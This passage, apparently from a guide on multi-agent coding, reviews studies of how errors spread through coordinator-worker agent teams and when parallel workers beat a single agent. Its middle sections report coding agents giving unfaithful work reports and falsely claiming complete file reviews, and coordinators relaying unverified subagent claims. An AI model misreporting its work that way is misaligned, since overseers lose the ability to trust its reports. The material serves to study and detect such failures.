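With these invented numbers, a team does better than a single agent only if the coordinator also checks how the parts fit together. Even that comparison favors the team, because somebody could check the single agent's work too.

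### A mistake in the plan reaches every worker

The calculation assumes that workers make mistakes independently. An error in the plan, such as giving amounts in euros when the payment company expects cents, breaks that assumption because every worker copies it.

If five workers each make independent mistakes 5% of the time, all five will be wrong in about one job in three million (0.05^5). If they all follow a plan that is wrong 5% of the time, all five will be wrong in one job in 20. The shared mistake still breaks fewer programs, 5% compared with 22.6% for independent mistakes, because any one worker's mistake is enough to break a program. Failures from a shared mistake are therefore rarer but larger, and comparing the workers' code won't reveal them.

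The coordinator is badly placed to catch such a mistake because it wrote the plan. Suppose it catches 60% of the workers' mistakes but none of its own. Leaving interfaces aside, adding a 5% chance of a wrong plan raises the team's failure rate from 9.6% to 14.1%. About a third of the remaining failures then come from the plan. That share grows as the coordinator gets better at checking its workers, and so does the benefit of having a person read the plan.

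Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, measured how the place where an error starts affects how far it spreads. They planted a known error in teams built with CrewAI and LangGraph, two toolkits that can arrange agents as a coordinator with workers. The error spread to 100% in both when it started with the coordinator, but only to 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph when it started with a worker.

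The low figures make sense because a worker in such a team can mislead the others only if the coordinator accepts the error and passes it on. In a coding team, errors can also spread through the code itself. The coordinator merges A's code into the program whether or not it passes on A's claims, and D can then read that code directly.

### What the factors of 17.2 and 4.4 measure

The factors in the table of invented numbers are all below 2. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) report much larger factors from an experiment: 17.2 for agents that work independently and 4.4 for a team with a coordinator.

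They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. Two involve programming or related work: SWE-bench Verified, which Liu and colleagues also used, and Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line jobs such as configuring a network. The researchers used only 20 tasks from each. The other four sets cover web research, financial analysis, office work and crafting objects in the game Minecraft. Each team had the same total computing budget as a single agent, so each member had less to work with.

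The last column below is calculated from the average success rates in the paper.

| Design | How the agents work | Tasks completed | Factor reported | Error rate divided by the single agent's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Alone | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | Three agents work alone and a program joins their answers without comparing them | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | Three agents debate the answer | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
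| Centralised | A coordinator directs three workers and checks their results | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | A coordinator directs workers, who also message each other | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

The reported factors can't be ratios of error rates. A team can't fail more than 100% of the time, so a ratio of 17.2 would require single agents to fail at most 5.8% of the time, but in this experiment they failed 53.4% of the time.

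Kim and colleagues define two factors. The task-level factor is the ratio of error rates, which they put at about 1.1 to 1.3. The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level factors, which use the tokens in the records of each run to estimate how much extra computing work results from coordination failures. Quoting 17.2 as "teams make 17 times as many errors" therefore confuses the two factors. The paper gives a formula for the task-level factor but describes the trace-level one only in words.

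The trace-level factor is hard to interpret even as a measure of extra work. It is highest for the independent agents, which never exchange messages, so one agent's error can't mislead another. The paper records a coordination failure rate of 0% for these agents. It also gives each design a single factor for all six sets of tasks, so the factor can't show whether programming is more or less prone to the problem. The factor had no significant effect of its own in the paper's statistical model of what determines success (p = 0.658).

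For programming, the ratio of error rates is more informative. On SWE-bench Verified, it is 1.16 for independent agents and 1.03 for a team with a coordinator, but both figures are rough because they are based on 20 tasks per model.

The paper's breakdown of errors by type is more useful for judging how much a coordinator catches. The rate of errors in which an agent left out something established earlier was 24.1% in independent teams and 8.3% in teams with a coordinator. For numerical mistakes, which include rounding and unit conversion errors, the rates were 23.2% and 18.3%. The refund error is a mistake about units, so it is the kind that a coordinator helped less with.

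On average, the designs in which agents checked each other's work had 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, though they didn't clearly complete more tasks. That reduction isn't quite the same as the share of mistakes caught, but if a coordinator caught about 23% of its workers' mistakes instead of 60%, the team of five would fail 17.9% of the time instead of 9.6%.

### A model of how agents adopt an error

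The third route needs a different kind of model, because the chance that D makes a mistake now depends on what A did. Xie and colleagues borrow one from the study of epidemics. An agent has adopted an error if its output states the error as fact or relies on it. Mentioning the error only to reject it doesn't count.

Let s be the probability that an agent has adopted the error. In the next round of messages it becomes:

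New s = (1 − δ)·s + (1 − s)·[1 − (1 − β·s₁)(1 − β·s₂)…]

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the probabilities that the agents this one reads messages from have the error. β is the chance that a message from an agent with the error passes it on, and δ is the chance that an agent with the error drops it in a given round. The first part of the formula covers an agent that already has the error and keeps it, and the second covers an agent that picks it up from at least one of the others.

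Suppose A reports that the refund table is correct and D reads the report. With β at 0.67 and δ at 0, the probability that D has accepted the claim is 67% after one round, 89% after two and 96% after three. If three agents make the same claim in one round, the probability reaches 96% in that round, even if all three copied the claim from A and so add no evidence. In the formula, repetition raises acceptance as much as independent confirmation would, and the agents apparently behaved in much the same way.

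Xie and colleagues fitted the two numbers to the spread they observed in teams with different structures:

| Structure | β | δ | Share of agents with the error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator with workers | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Chain, each agent passing work to the next | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with some sideways messages | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
| All agents message each other | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

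The δ column is the most worrying because even at 0.025, an agent that has accepted the error has only a 22% chance of dropping it within ten rounds.

In the model, an error can also grow from a small start if β·ρ > δ, where ρ (the spectral radius of the network) measures how strongly agents feed messages back to one another. For five agents that all read each other, ρ is 4, so β·ρ is 0.37 × 4, far more than the δ of 0.025. For a one-way chain, ρ is zero and the condition predicts no growth, even though an error can travel from the first agent to the last. The condition is therefore of little use for the simplest case, in which A finishes and D takes over. Xie and colleagues call the measure based on this condition a heuristic and warn against using it as a calibrated prediction of risk.

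In a further test with six toolkits, the planted error was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. It reached every agent in five of the six, including, in some teams, an agent whose role was to review or test the work.

The test probably overstates how easily an ordinary mistake spreads, because the researchers put the notice into the first agent's standing instructions, which agents have good reason to trust. When the researchers put a plainly worded false claim into ordinary messages instead, it seldom reached the final result, though more persuasive versions usually did. The main exception was MetaGPT, where a plainly worded claim reached the result in 46.7% of runs on multi-step mathematics and logic problems. A plan or a brief is closer to an instruction than to a message, so the study is better evidence about the coordinator's mistakes than about a worker's.

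Xie and colleagues also looked at the timing of corrections. When a correction came at the second step, an average of 1.0 rounds of work already contained the error. The average was 2.9 rounds at the fourth step and 3.9 at the sixth. These figures don't measure how hard the work was to repair. Still, someone who corrects the unit after D has written the monthly report has two pieces of code to fix instead of one.

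### Errors that later work inherits

Agent D inherited its error from code, not from a message. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Milestone*, measured this kind of inheritance over long stretches of work, though with one agent instead of a team. They divided the history of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones. Each milestone was a coherent piece of development, and many depended on earlier ones. An agent worked through a project's milestones, keeping the code it had written. For comparison, agents also attempted each milestone separately, starting from a correct version of the project.

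The score for a milestone combines how many of the required new tests pass with how well the agent avoided breaking old ones. The best models scored over 80% on separate milestones, but the best score was 38% in a continuous run, where models had to build on their own earlier code. The gap was widest for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% on separate milestones and 21.1% in the continuous run.

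The agents could still write new features, and the number of new tests they got to pass grew steadily throughout the run. But each milestone also broke some old functions, and the agents didn't repair them fast enough, so the balance between repairs and breakages stopped improving.

Deng and colleagues then traced the errors of Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, following each test that started to fail until the agent fixed it or the run ended. Early in a project, many failures were new. Later, failures inherited from earlier milestones and tests that could no longer run increasingly dominated. Logic mistakes, where the agent changed the right thing but incorrectly, accounted for about 57% of the events. That figure is approximate because a language model assigned the causes.

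The models date from late 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones would surely score higher. How the result carries over to teams is also uncertain. A worker that takes over another's code hasn't seen the reasoning behind it, so it may find errors harder to trace. But it also hasn't spent hours treating that code as finished, so it might question something the original author no longer would.

How agents worked also affected their scores. The lowest-scoring agents repeatedly edited the same files and seldom ran tests. Tests can reveal an error before the next milestone starts, when no later work depends on it.

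### Reports that overstate what a worker checked

A coordinator often reads a worker's report before deciding whether to build on the result. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found false claims in such reports but couldn't measure how common they were. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the records of the work and found that 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support.

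If five workers' reports were each this unreliable, independently of one another, all five would be free of unsupported claims only 10% of the time (0.63^5). Many of these claims may be harmless, and some may be true. But a coordinator that accepts every sentence from five workers will probably accept at least one that it shouldn't.

In a separate collection of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them, 69% overstated success. In one case, a program kept reporting that database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and wrote that the tables would now exist before anything read them. The same errors came back because the code meant to create the tables split its instructions into pieces and discarded every piece that began with a comment, which all of them did. The agent had made the change it described, so a coordinator that only checked whether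 the change was there would have believed the report.

Once a user had challenged a claim, resolving it took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and almost 13 minutes of the agent's time. A coordinator that doesn't challenge its workers saves that time at first but may spend more later, when another worker's code fails.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested the narrower question of whether agents that review files honestly report how much they read. They gave each of twelve models up to five jobs, such as looking for security problems in a billing service or deciding whether a payment service was ready for release. All the files for a job fitted into the model's context window. The researchers prompted the agent to report the scope of its review and did not pressure it to lie.

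The researchers counted a file as opened if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's conversation. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 68% of runs. The table shows the results for four of the models and for all twelve together.

| Model | Opened every file | Admitted a gap | Didn't mention the gap | Claimed a complete review that wasn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
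| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| All twelve models | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% |

More than half of the runs therefore ended with a misleading account of the review. The accounts differed between models mainly in how they were misleading. Grok-4.6 usually did not mention the gap, while Claude Opus 5 always mentioned the scope of its review but often described it incorrectly.

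Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed the defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. An agent that skips files will miss more defects whatever it reports afterwards, but a false claim also leaves the reader with no reason to send another agent to check the skipped files.

In a separate experiment with six of the models, the researchers required some agents to use workers and forbade others from using them. Agents that had to delegate covered the files better, which fits the vendors' argument that several context windows can take in more than one window can. But when a review with workers was incomplete, the final report was usually still misleading. The coordinator may simply pass on what its workers claim. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from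 subagents to users without verifying them".

The log records which files an agent opened, so a coordinating program could attach that list to each report automatically. Claims such as "this fixes the crash" are harder to check, because somebody has to compare them with the results of the tests and commands. Yang and colleagues built a detector for misleading reports, using GPT-6 Astra and the patterns they had found. It scored 93% against their own judgements of 419 reports, on a measure that weights honest and misleading reports equally. The same model scored about 13 points lower when simply asked to look for false claims.

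### Review agents

The usual way to catch errors before they pass from one agent to the next is to add an agent that reviews the work in between. Cognition reported in 2026 that its review agent finds an average of two bugs per pull request, 58% of them severe. These are the company's figures for its own product, and they don't include the bugs the reviewer missed. But if they are even roughly right, code that an agent treats as finished often still has bugs, and reviewing it is worthwhile.

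A reviewer may notice more problems if it doesn't share the writer's conversation. Agent B's conversation is full of amounts in dollars, so when B rereads its call to A's save function, 12.50 looks normal. A reviewer that starts from the merged code has to work out the unit from the code. If it follows the value into A's function, it will find the conversion that turns 12.50 into 12. A fresh reviewer also has less old material to distract it, and it hasn't read B's claim that the tests pass.

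This advantage depends on what the reviewer receives. If it gets only B's code, it can't see the conversion in A's. If it gets the workers' summaries, it may adopt their mistakes, much as the reviewers in Xie and colleagues' teams adopted the planted error along with everyone else. If it gets the coordinator's plan as its standard, it will approve any mistake in the plan. The most useful material for catching this error would be the merged code and the owner's original request, and the reviewer should also be able to run the program.

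Suppose the coordinator and a reviewer each catch 60% of the workers' mistakes. If their misses are independent, 16% of mistakes get past both, and the team of five fails 3.9% of the time. If they miss the same mistakes, the reviewer adds nothing, and the team still fails 9.6% of the time. If both run on the same model, the failure rate is probably between these two. A reviewer that runs on another company's model may help, though the Claude and GPT models that Zhu and colleagues tested tended to make the same choices.

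A reviewer's verdict is also an agent's report. Three of the five jobs Smyth and colleagues set were code reviews of the kind a coordinator might order before a merge. A reviewer's message that it has checked every file and found no problems therefore needs to be checked against the log, just like a worker's claim that the tests pass. Anyone reading the log can see whether the reviewer ever opened the file with A's save function.

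## When parallel agents do better or worse than one agent

A team of agents makes errors that a single agent would not, but it can also read and check more. Whether the owner of the web shop should let a coordinator start workers depends on which effect is larger and what the extra work costs. Two large studies from 2026 compare the same products with and without workers.

### Three products, with workers and without

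Li and colleagues ran Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code on 354 tasks, once with workers allowed and once without, for a total of 2,124 runs. The model, the prompt and the time limit were the same both times. The tasks came from five collections:

- SWE-bench Verified: fixing reported bugs, usually with a small change
- RepoZero: rewriting Python packages in JavaScript, or C code in Rust
- NL2Repo: writing a Python library from a written specification
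- ProgramBench: rebuilding a command-line program from its documentation and a working copy without the source code
- LoopsBench: a long series of development steps that depend on one another

The table shows the percentage of tasks solved completely, first with workers and then without. The last two rows follow from the paper's figures for each collection.

| Collection (tasks) | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
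|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (100) | 71.0 / 71.0 | 59.0 / 83.0 | 59.0 / 77.0 |
| RepoZero (150) | 40.7 / 40.0 | 26.7 / 42.7 | 38.7 / 37.3 |
| NL2Repo (26) | 57.7 / 34.6 | 65.4 / 57.7 | 46.2 / 57.7 |
| ProgramBench (50) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| LoopsBench (28) | 25.0 / 21.4 | 21.4 / 7.1 | 25.0 / 25.0 |
| All tasks (354) | 43.5 / 41.2 | 34.5 / 46.3 | 38.4 / 43.8 |
| Tokens with workers, as a multiple | 3.31 | 1.41 | 2.36 |

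The overall losses for Claude Code and Kimi Code are too large to plausibly be due to chance, but Codex's gain could easily be. The error amplification factors are 1.22 for Claude Code, 1.10 for Kimi Code and 0.96 for Codex.

Codex solved only six more NL2Repo libraries with workers than without them, 15 instead of 9. A library counts as solved only if it passes every test, and the average share of tests passed rose only from 86.2% to 88.8%.

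Using workers helped more on collections whose tasks require more code. A bug fix of a few lines leaves little work to divide. Averaged over the three products, workers lowered the share of tests passed by 8.3 points on RepoZero, whose tasks require the least code. They made no difference on NL2Repo, and raised the share by 1.2 points on ProgramBench and by 4.3 points on LoopsBench, whose tasks require the most.

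On the hardest LoopsBench tasks, Claude Code started an average of 134 workers per task and Kimi Code 67. Codex rarely had more than three running at once, and it was the only product that did not lose tasks overall. But each product ran its own model, so Codex's small teams may not be the reason.

Li and colleagues point out that workers solved some tasks that the same product failed alone. On SWE-bench Verified, Codex solved nine tasks only with workers and nine others only without them. They read this as a sign that workers extend what an agent can do. But they ran each task only once per setting, and an agent that attempts the same tasks twice will also solve some different ones the second time.

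Codex solved eight more tasks with workers than without them, but it used about 2.6 billion more tokens, or 324 million per extra task. Without workers, it used 7.7 million tokens for each task it solved. The run with workers finished sooner in only 102 of the 366 cases that a product solved both with and without workers.

### Four classes of failure

Two people independently read each of the 1,062 runs with workers and compared it with the same product's run without workers. They found 804 instances of poor coordination in 650 of the runs and sorted them into four classes.

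| Class | Instances | Most common form |
|---|---|---|
| Shared files and merging | 267 (33%) | One agent overwrites another's output (120) |
| Managing workers after they start | 233 (29%) | A worker stops before it has finished (128) |
| Dividing and assigning the work | 229 (28%) | Too many workers for the time available (154) |
| Passing on context | 75 (9%) | A retry starts without the earlier findings (25) |

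Kimi Code divided the work badly when it had to rebuild a Python library called verifiers. The coordinator gave five workers the parsers, the utilities, the documentation, the example environments and a mock client. No agent got the core module, and the finished library passed none of the official tests. A person who knew the library could have seen this gap in the task list.

Workers rebuilding another library, python-fsutil, had poor context because they received separate files without a complete description of how the files should connect. One worker wrote a function that returns a file's permissions as a whole number, but another wrote tests that expected text such as "755". The combined code had nine failures in its first test run, and the coordinator had to reconcile the two versions.

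Shared files caused trouble even where the plan kept the tasks apart. In a Claude Code run, two workers used the same temporary folder, /tmp/t1, for their test data. One deleted and recreated the folder after the other had filled it, so the second worker continued with the wrong data. Separate working copies of the project wouldn't have prevented this, because the temporary folder lies outside them. In another case, a worker replaced the computer's copy of Git, and later commands used the altered program.

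In the seqtk run, Kimi Code's coordinator divided the work sensibly among 20 workers but was still waiting for most of them when time ran out. It had assumed that workers could run for two hours, although the whole job had a limit of 40 minutes. Two workers reported back at 22.3 and 26.7 minutes, but the coordinator took no further action. The deadline cut off the other 18, five of which had already written their source files. The resulting program could be built, but it lacked several commands, including seq, whose worker never wrote it. It passed 92 of 440 tests. If the coordinator had stopped waiting at 30 minutes, it could have tested the available files and perhaps written some of the missing commands itself.

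The refund error would belong to the context class, but the annotators found only five cases where agents had not agreed on an interface. They may have missed some, since a mismatch between cents and dollars leaves no error message in the record. Still, overwritten files and wasted time were far more common, which is a reason to worry about them first.

### How far time limits explain the losses

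Since both settings had the same time limit, time spent briefing workers and waiting for them left less time for the code. The two most common failures were having too many workers for the time available and cutting workers off before they finished. Together they make up 282 of the 804 instances of failure, or 35%.

At least one of these instances still produced a working program. In that RepoZero run, Claude Code had already built and checked its program when it started a ten-minute wait for an unfinished worker. The run hit the limit during the wait, but the program passed all 39 official tests.

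On RepoZero, Claude Code averaged 39.3 minutes with workers and 29.0 without. The paper states a time limit only for seqtk, which was 40 minutes. If RepoZero had the same limit, nearly every run with workers must have come close to it. In several of the paper's RepoZero examples, the deadline interrupted workers or coordinators. Time pressure probably explains a good part of the loss from using workers.

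Longer run time explains much less of the drop on SWE-bench Verified. Kimi Code solved 18 fewer tasks with workers, although its average run was only 0.8 minutes longer. Claude Code solved 24 fewer, and its runs were about ten minutes longer, so time may have contributed to its drop.

On ProgramBench, Claude Code and Kimi Code averaged 39 to 40 minutes with or without workers and passed less than 2% of the tests. They evidently ran out of time in both settings, so we can learn almost nothing about teams from these results.

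### Building whole programs with more time

In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) drew 30 tasks at random from each of two benchmarks, NL2Repo and ProgramBench. They ran the tasks in Codex, either with one agent or with an agent that was allowed to start workers. Agents had up to four hours and decided when they had finished. The score is the average share of hidden tests passed.

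| Model and collection | One agent | With workers | Cost with workers, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, NL2Repo | 67.7% | 70.6% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ProgramBench | 76.2% | 77.4% | 3.2 |
| GPT-6 Sol, ProgramBench | 69.5% | 71.0% | 3.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, ProgramBench | 79.5% | 84.2% | 2.6 |

These small gains of 1 to 5 points are close to what Li and colleagues found for Codex, using different models and time limits. By the same measure, Codex's score rose by 2.6 points on NL2Repo and 4.8 on ProgramBench, but it used nearly three times as many tokens.

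A gain of this size is weak evidence about any single task. Two runs with the same setup differed by an average of about 7 points per ProgramBench task, and on 10 of the 30 tasks the gain changed sign when Lyu and colleagues repeated the comparison. One task, a small command shell called hush, accounts for 2.5 of the 4.7 points in the last row.

For the same money, a single agent did as well as the team or better. After $3 of spending on ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol alone had reached 67.6%, while the team had produced nothing that passed a test. When the coordinator used a smaller, cheaper model for the workers, the team scored lower than the single agent on both collections and still cost more.

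The team produced results sooner on NL2Repo, where its code passed 47% of the tests after five minutes, compared with 17% for one agent. NL2Repo's tests check each module separately, so a finished module can pass its tests before the others exist. ProgramBench's tests run the whole program, so none pass until an agent has written the file that connects the modules. The coordinator wrote that file after a median of 11.6 minutes, compared with 9.0 minutes for a single agent.

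The results in Claude Code were similar, though based on only ten tasks from each collection. With Opus 5.5, workers raised the ProgramBench score from 90.7% to 95.5% at 3.1 times the cost. They lowered the NL2Repo score from 94.4% to 90.5%, almost entirely because of one library.

### What the workers contributed

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the workers wrote almost no code. In one set of 30 ProgramBench runs, the coordinators started 331 workers, and only two of them wrote part of the program itself. The rest ran the original program, called the reference program, and reported how it behaved. The gain in these runs therefore came mostly from extra checking.

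A single agent tended to check its work too little. Lyu and colleagues read 17 of its runs on hard tasks and found that each stopped right after one of the agent's own checks passed. One task was to rebuild gittype, a typing practice program. The agent merged normal output and error messages into one stream before comparing its program's output with the original's, so it couldn't see that its program sent some error messages to the wrong stream. At least 56 hidden tests failed for that reason.

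The researchers then added one sentence to the single agent's prompt, telling the agent to try every command and option of the reference program before writing code, record the results, and check them all before finishing. They tested this on 16 hard ProgramBench tasks. The table gives average gains in points, with medians in brackets.

| Model | One agent | Gain from workers | Gain from the sentence |
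|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | +8.8 (+4.9) | +6.7 (+1.3) |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5% | +6.0 (+6.7) | +0.8 (+2.5) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | +2.8 (+3.1) | −1.5 (−0.8) |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, giving one agent the extra sentence recovered three quarters of the average gain from using workers. The sentence raised the cost by 50%, while workers raised it by 275%. The best case was atlas, a tool for managing database structures, where one agent scored 47% for $2.20, the team scored 77% for $31, and one agent with the extra sentence scored 75% for $3.80. But the medians show that a few such tasks produced most of the benefit. On a typical hard task, the sentence recovered only about a quarter of what workers added.

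The sentence had little effect on the two newer models. A reminder was probably less useful for GPT-6.1 Sol because it already worked for 67 minutes on its own before stopping, compared with 32 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that newer models gain less from workers. On the hard tasks, the average gain fell from 8.8 to 2.8 points with newer models, but about half of that drop comes from quinn, a library for network connections. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97% working alone on quinn and 68% with workers, after one worker added a module that made every connection wait 30 seconds. Without quinn, the average gain falls from 8.1 to 4.9 points. On the randomly drawn tasks, the gain rose with newer models, from 1.2 to 4.7 points. It is too early to say that better models will make workers unnecessary.

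Existing tests can also replace the checking that workers do. On sqlparse, a library from NL2Repo, a single agent scored 71.5% and teams averaged 82.0%. When the researchers gave the agents 93 of the 461 tests to run as they worked, the single agent scored 86.7% on the remaining tests and two teams scored 86.1% and 87.0%.

### Runs of up to 20 hours

In another experiment, the researchers told agents to continue each time they stopped. They also told the coordinator to use workers aggressively, up to 20 of them, and give each its own module, so workers now wrote much of the code. The table shows the results with GPT-5.6 Sol on three hard tasks, with differences calculated from unrounded scores.

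| Program to rebuild | One agent | With workers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| delta, which displays changes to files | 75.2% (20 hours, $260) | 91.5% (8.5 hours, $1,201) | +16.2 |
| lightningcss, which compresses web style sheets | 77.1% (18.2 hours, $435) | 77.7% (4 hours, $269) | +0.6 |
| solar, a compiler for the Solidity language | 66.4% (8.4 hours, $128) | 46.0% (4 hours, $73) | −20.4 |

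The runs had different lengths and costs, so the last column exaggerates some of the differences. When the team on delta had spent $260, it led by about 9 points instead of 16.

On delta, the single agent got stuck fixing test cases it had generated itself. After six hours, its program matched the original on all 34 examples supplied with the task, so it began to generate random test cases. In its last six hours, it spent 79% of its rounds of editing and testing on those cases and barely touched several features that still failed hidden tests. The team's coordinator kept assigning new features, so the workers didn't all concentrate on the same area.

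Starting a new conversation can break this habit without any workers. The researchers cleared a single agent's conversation every three hours and let it continue from its own code. With GPT-6.1 Sol on delta, two runs with this method scored 89.3% and 91.7%, about the same as a team at equal cost (90.1%). An agent that kept its old conversation scored 82.5%. With GPT-5.6 Sol, however, the single agent still scored 5.5 to 8.7 points below the team when its conversation was cleared.

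The single agent also wrote all 7,728 lines of its program in one file, while the team wrote 22 files. This difference may explain the remaining gap, but the researchers did not test its effect.

### Where dividing the code broke it

On solar, the coordinator caused the most visible damage. It added a check that rejected any piece of text followed by a line break, which made the compiler reject every line that imports another file. The 27 tests it then ran all passed, but they used only single-line programs. The team's final program failed 434 tests that the single agent's passed. The team's program had passed 138 of these earlier but began failing them while only the coordinator was writing code, and it had never passed the other 296. In two repeat runs, the team lost fewer working tests but still finished behind the single agent.

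Across the long runs, Lyu and colleagues traced 15 cases in which a team's edit to shared code broke other features. Only six cases involved a worker's code, and those six accounted for 20 of the 359 tests that teams once passed but later failed permanently.

That count leaves out features that never worked because no agent wrote the code to connect them. When a team rebuilt the programming language Lua, the coordinator wrote the core and gave each of nine standard libraries to a worker. The debugging and task-switching libraries needed to know which functions the core was running, but the core didn't provide this information and no worker had the job of adding it. The single agent's program passed 76 tests that the team's failed, and 69 of those depended on the missing connection. The team finished at 90.1% after two hours and the single agent at 94.5% after four.

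The core and the libraries each had an owner, but the connection between them had none. The refund plan has the same gap.

### Dividing work by what depends on what

A coordinator can avoid some of these failures by working out how the parts depend on one another before it assigns them. Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, built a system called CAID that works as follows:

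1. The coordinator draws up a graph of the tasks, with an arrow from each task to those that need its result.
2. A task becomes available only when the code for everything it depends on is in the main version of the project.
3. The coordinator gives each worker a structured brief with file paths, functions to write and dependencies. Files that depend heavily on each other go to the same worker.
4. The worker writes and tests its code in its own working copy, then submits it.
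5. The coordinator merges the code. If Git finds a conflict, the worker that caused it fetches the latest version and resolves the conflict.
6. The coordinator updates the graph and assigns the next task.

In the refund example, A would finish the database code before B and C started. B could then read A's function and see that it takes amounts in cents. But this order is slower than starting all three agents together. If each part takes 20 minutes, one agent needs 60 minutes, three agents that start together need 20, and CAID's order needs 40, not counting time for merging and fixes.

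Geng and Neubig tested CAID on writing Python libraries with the official tests available (Commit0) and on reproducing the code of research papers (PaperBench). The scores are percentages.

| Model | Commit0, one agent | Commit0, CAID | PaperBench, one agent | PaperBench, CAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1 | 59.1 | 57.2 | 63.3 |
| GLM 4.7 | 42.9 | 46.5 | 38.0 | 45.4 |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 42.3 | 57.0 | 10.5 | 36.1 |

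The paper's abstract gives only the largest gains, 14.7 and 25.6 points, both from MiniMax 2.5. The strongest model gained about 6 points on each benchmark, at roughly four times the cost on Commit0 and twice the cost on PaperBench. CAID also took longer than one agent in every case. These models are from 2025 or early 2026, and a newer agent might gain less.

Separate working copies mattered to a team's score. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on PaperBench, a team that shared one folder scored 55.5%, below the single agent, even though the coordinator had told the workers to avoid each other's files. On Commit0, scores rose when the team grew from two workers to four but fell when it grew to eight.

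How well the work was divided still depended on the coordinator. Of two CAID runs on the minitorch library, one passed 34.3% of the tests and the other 8.7%. In the better run, the coordinator assigned a worker to autodiff.py, a file much of the library depends on. In the other, it never assigned that file to anyone, and the team passed fewer tests than a single agent (17.4%).

*When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026) tests a related system, Co-Coder, which also keeps closely connected files together. It compares four ways of working on DevEval, a collection of software projects:

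| Method | Pass rate | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, in sequence | 56.8% | 800 s | $0.25 |
| Parallel workers, divided by file | 57.7% | 806 s | $0.36 |
| Claude Code agent team | 54.1% | 536 s | not given |
| Co-Coder | 68.1% | 442 s | $0.18 |

Dividing by file saved no time because workers wrote interfaces that didn't match and then had to redo the code. Co-Coder was better, faster and cheaper than one agent, the most favourable result for dividing work among these studies. On a project called hone, it passed an average of 6.0 of 7 tests, compared with 2.3 for one agent. Judging by the cost, the projects were probably small, so it isn't clear that the savings would carry over to programs that take hours to write.

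Both systems divide a task before measuring the finished code. *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026) proposes a wider test, MSEval, in which a team starts from requirements, divides the work, deploys a complete web system and improves it after feedback. The test also counts the time and tokens used. A single score for the first version would not show whether a team that handles the refund request well at first struggles when the owner reports a wrong amount.

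### A compiler built by 16 agents

Lyu and colleagues describe an Anthropic project in which 16 Claude agents working in parallel wrote a 100,000-line C compiler that can build a bootable version of Linux. A compiler translates source code into a program that a computer can run.

The agents had GCC, an established C compiler, as a reference, which made errors much easier to find. An agent could compile the same C program with both GCC and the new compiler, run the two compiled programs and compare their outputs, without needing a person to supply the right answer for each test. If the outputs differed on a valid program with a predictable result, the new compiler was very probably wrong, whichever agent wrote the faulty part.

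Checking against a reference finds errors only in the cases that somebody tests. The team on solar also had a reference, but its coordinator tested only one-line programs after the harmful edit. The compiler shows that a team can finish such a job, but not how far one agent would have got with the same budget.

A new refund feature has no older version to compare it with. The owner can partly make up for this by stating a few expected results in advance, as in the $12.50 refund test.

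### When dividing the work pays

The evidence favours workers under fairly narrow conditions:

- **The parts need little from one another.** In one of Li and colleagues' examples, Kimi Code gave eight workers the packaging and checks for a library while the coordinator wrote the core. The job took 468 seconds instead of 734, and both versions passed every test.
- **Someone owns each connection.** One agent has to define how the parts exchange data and test them together, as the Lua case shows.
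- **There is an independent way to check the result.** A reference program or good tests will do, though these also help a single agent.
- **The coordinator has time left to combine the work.** It should set a time at which it stops waiting and takes over unfinished tasks.
- **The result is worth several times the cost.** This is most likely on large or hard jobs, or when an early partial result is useful.

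Workers can also help by trying the same job in different ways. In a Codex run, the coordinator and a worker each rebuilt the environment for the programming game Halite. The coordinator then combined the worker's maps with its own communication code, and the resulting program passed 292 of 391 tests. The run without workers produced a program that couldn't be built.

Before paying for a team, a user can try cheaper remedies: tell one agent to check its work more, give it tests, or start a fresh conversation when progress slows. The refund feature is small and its three parts depend closely on each other, so one agent could probably write all of it. A worker would be more useful afterwards, running the $12.50 refund test on the finished code.

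## When a person should check again during the work

The owner of the web shop cannot catch agent B's mistake with dollars and cents by reading the refund plan, however carefully, because B has not made it yet. Somebody has to check again after the work has started. Checking after every action would use up the time the agents should save, but a single check at the end would let later steps build on an early error.

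### What it costs to find an error late

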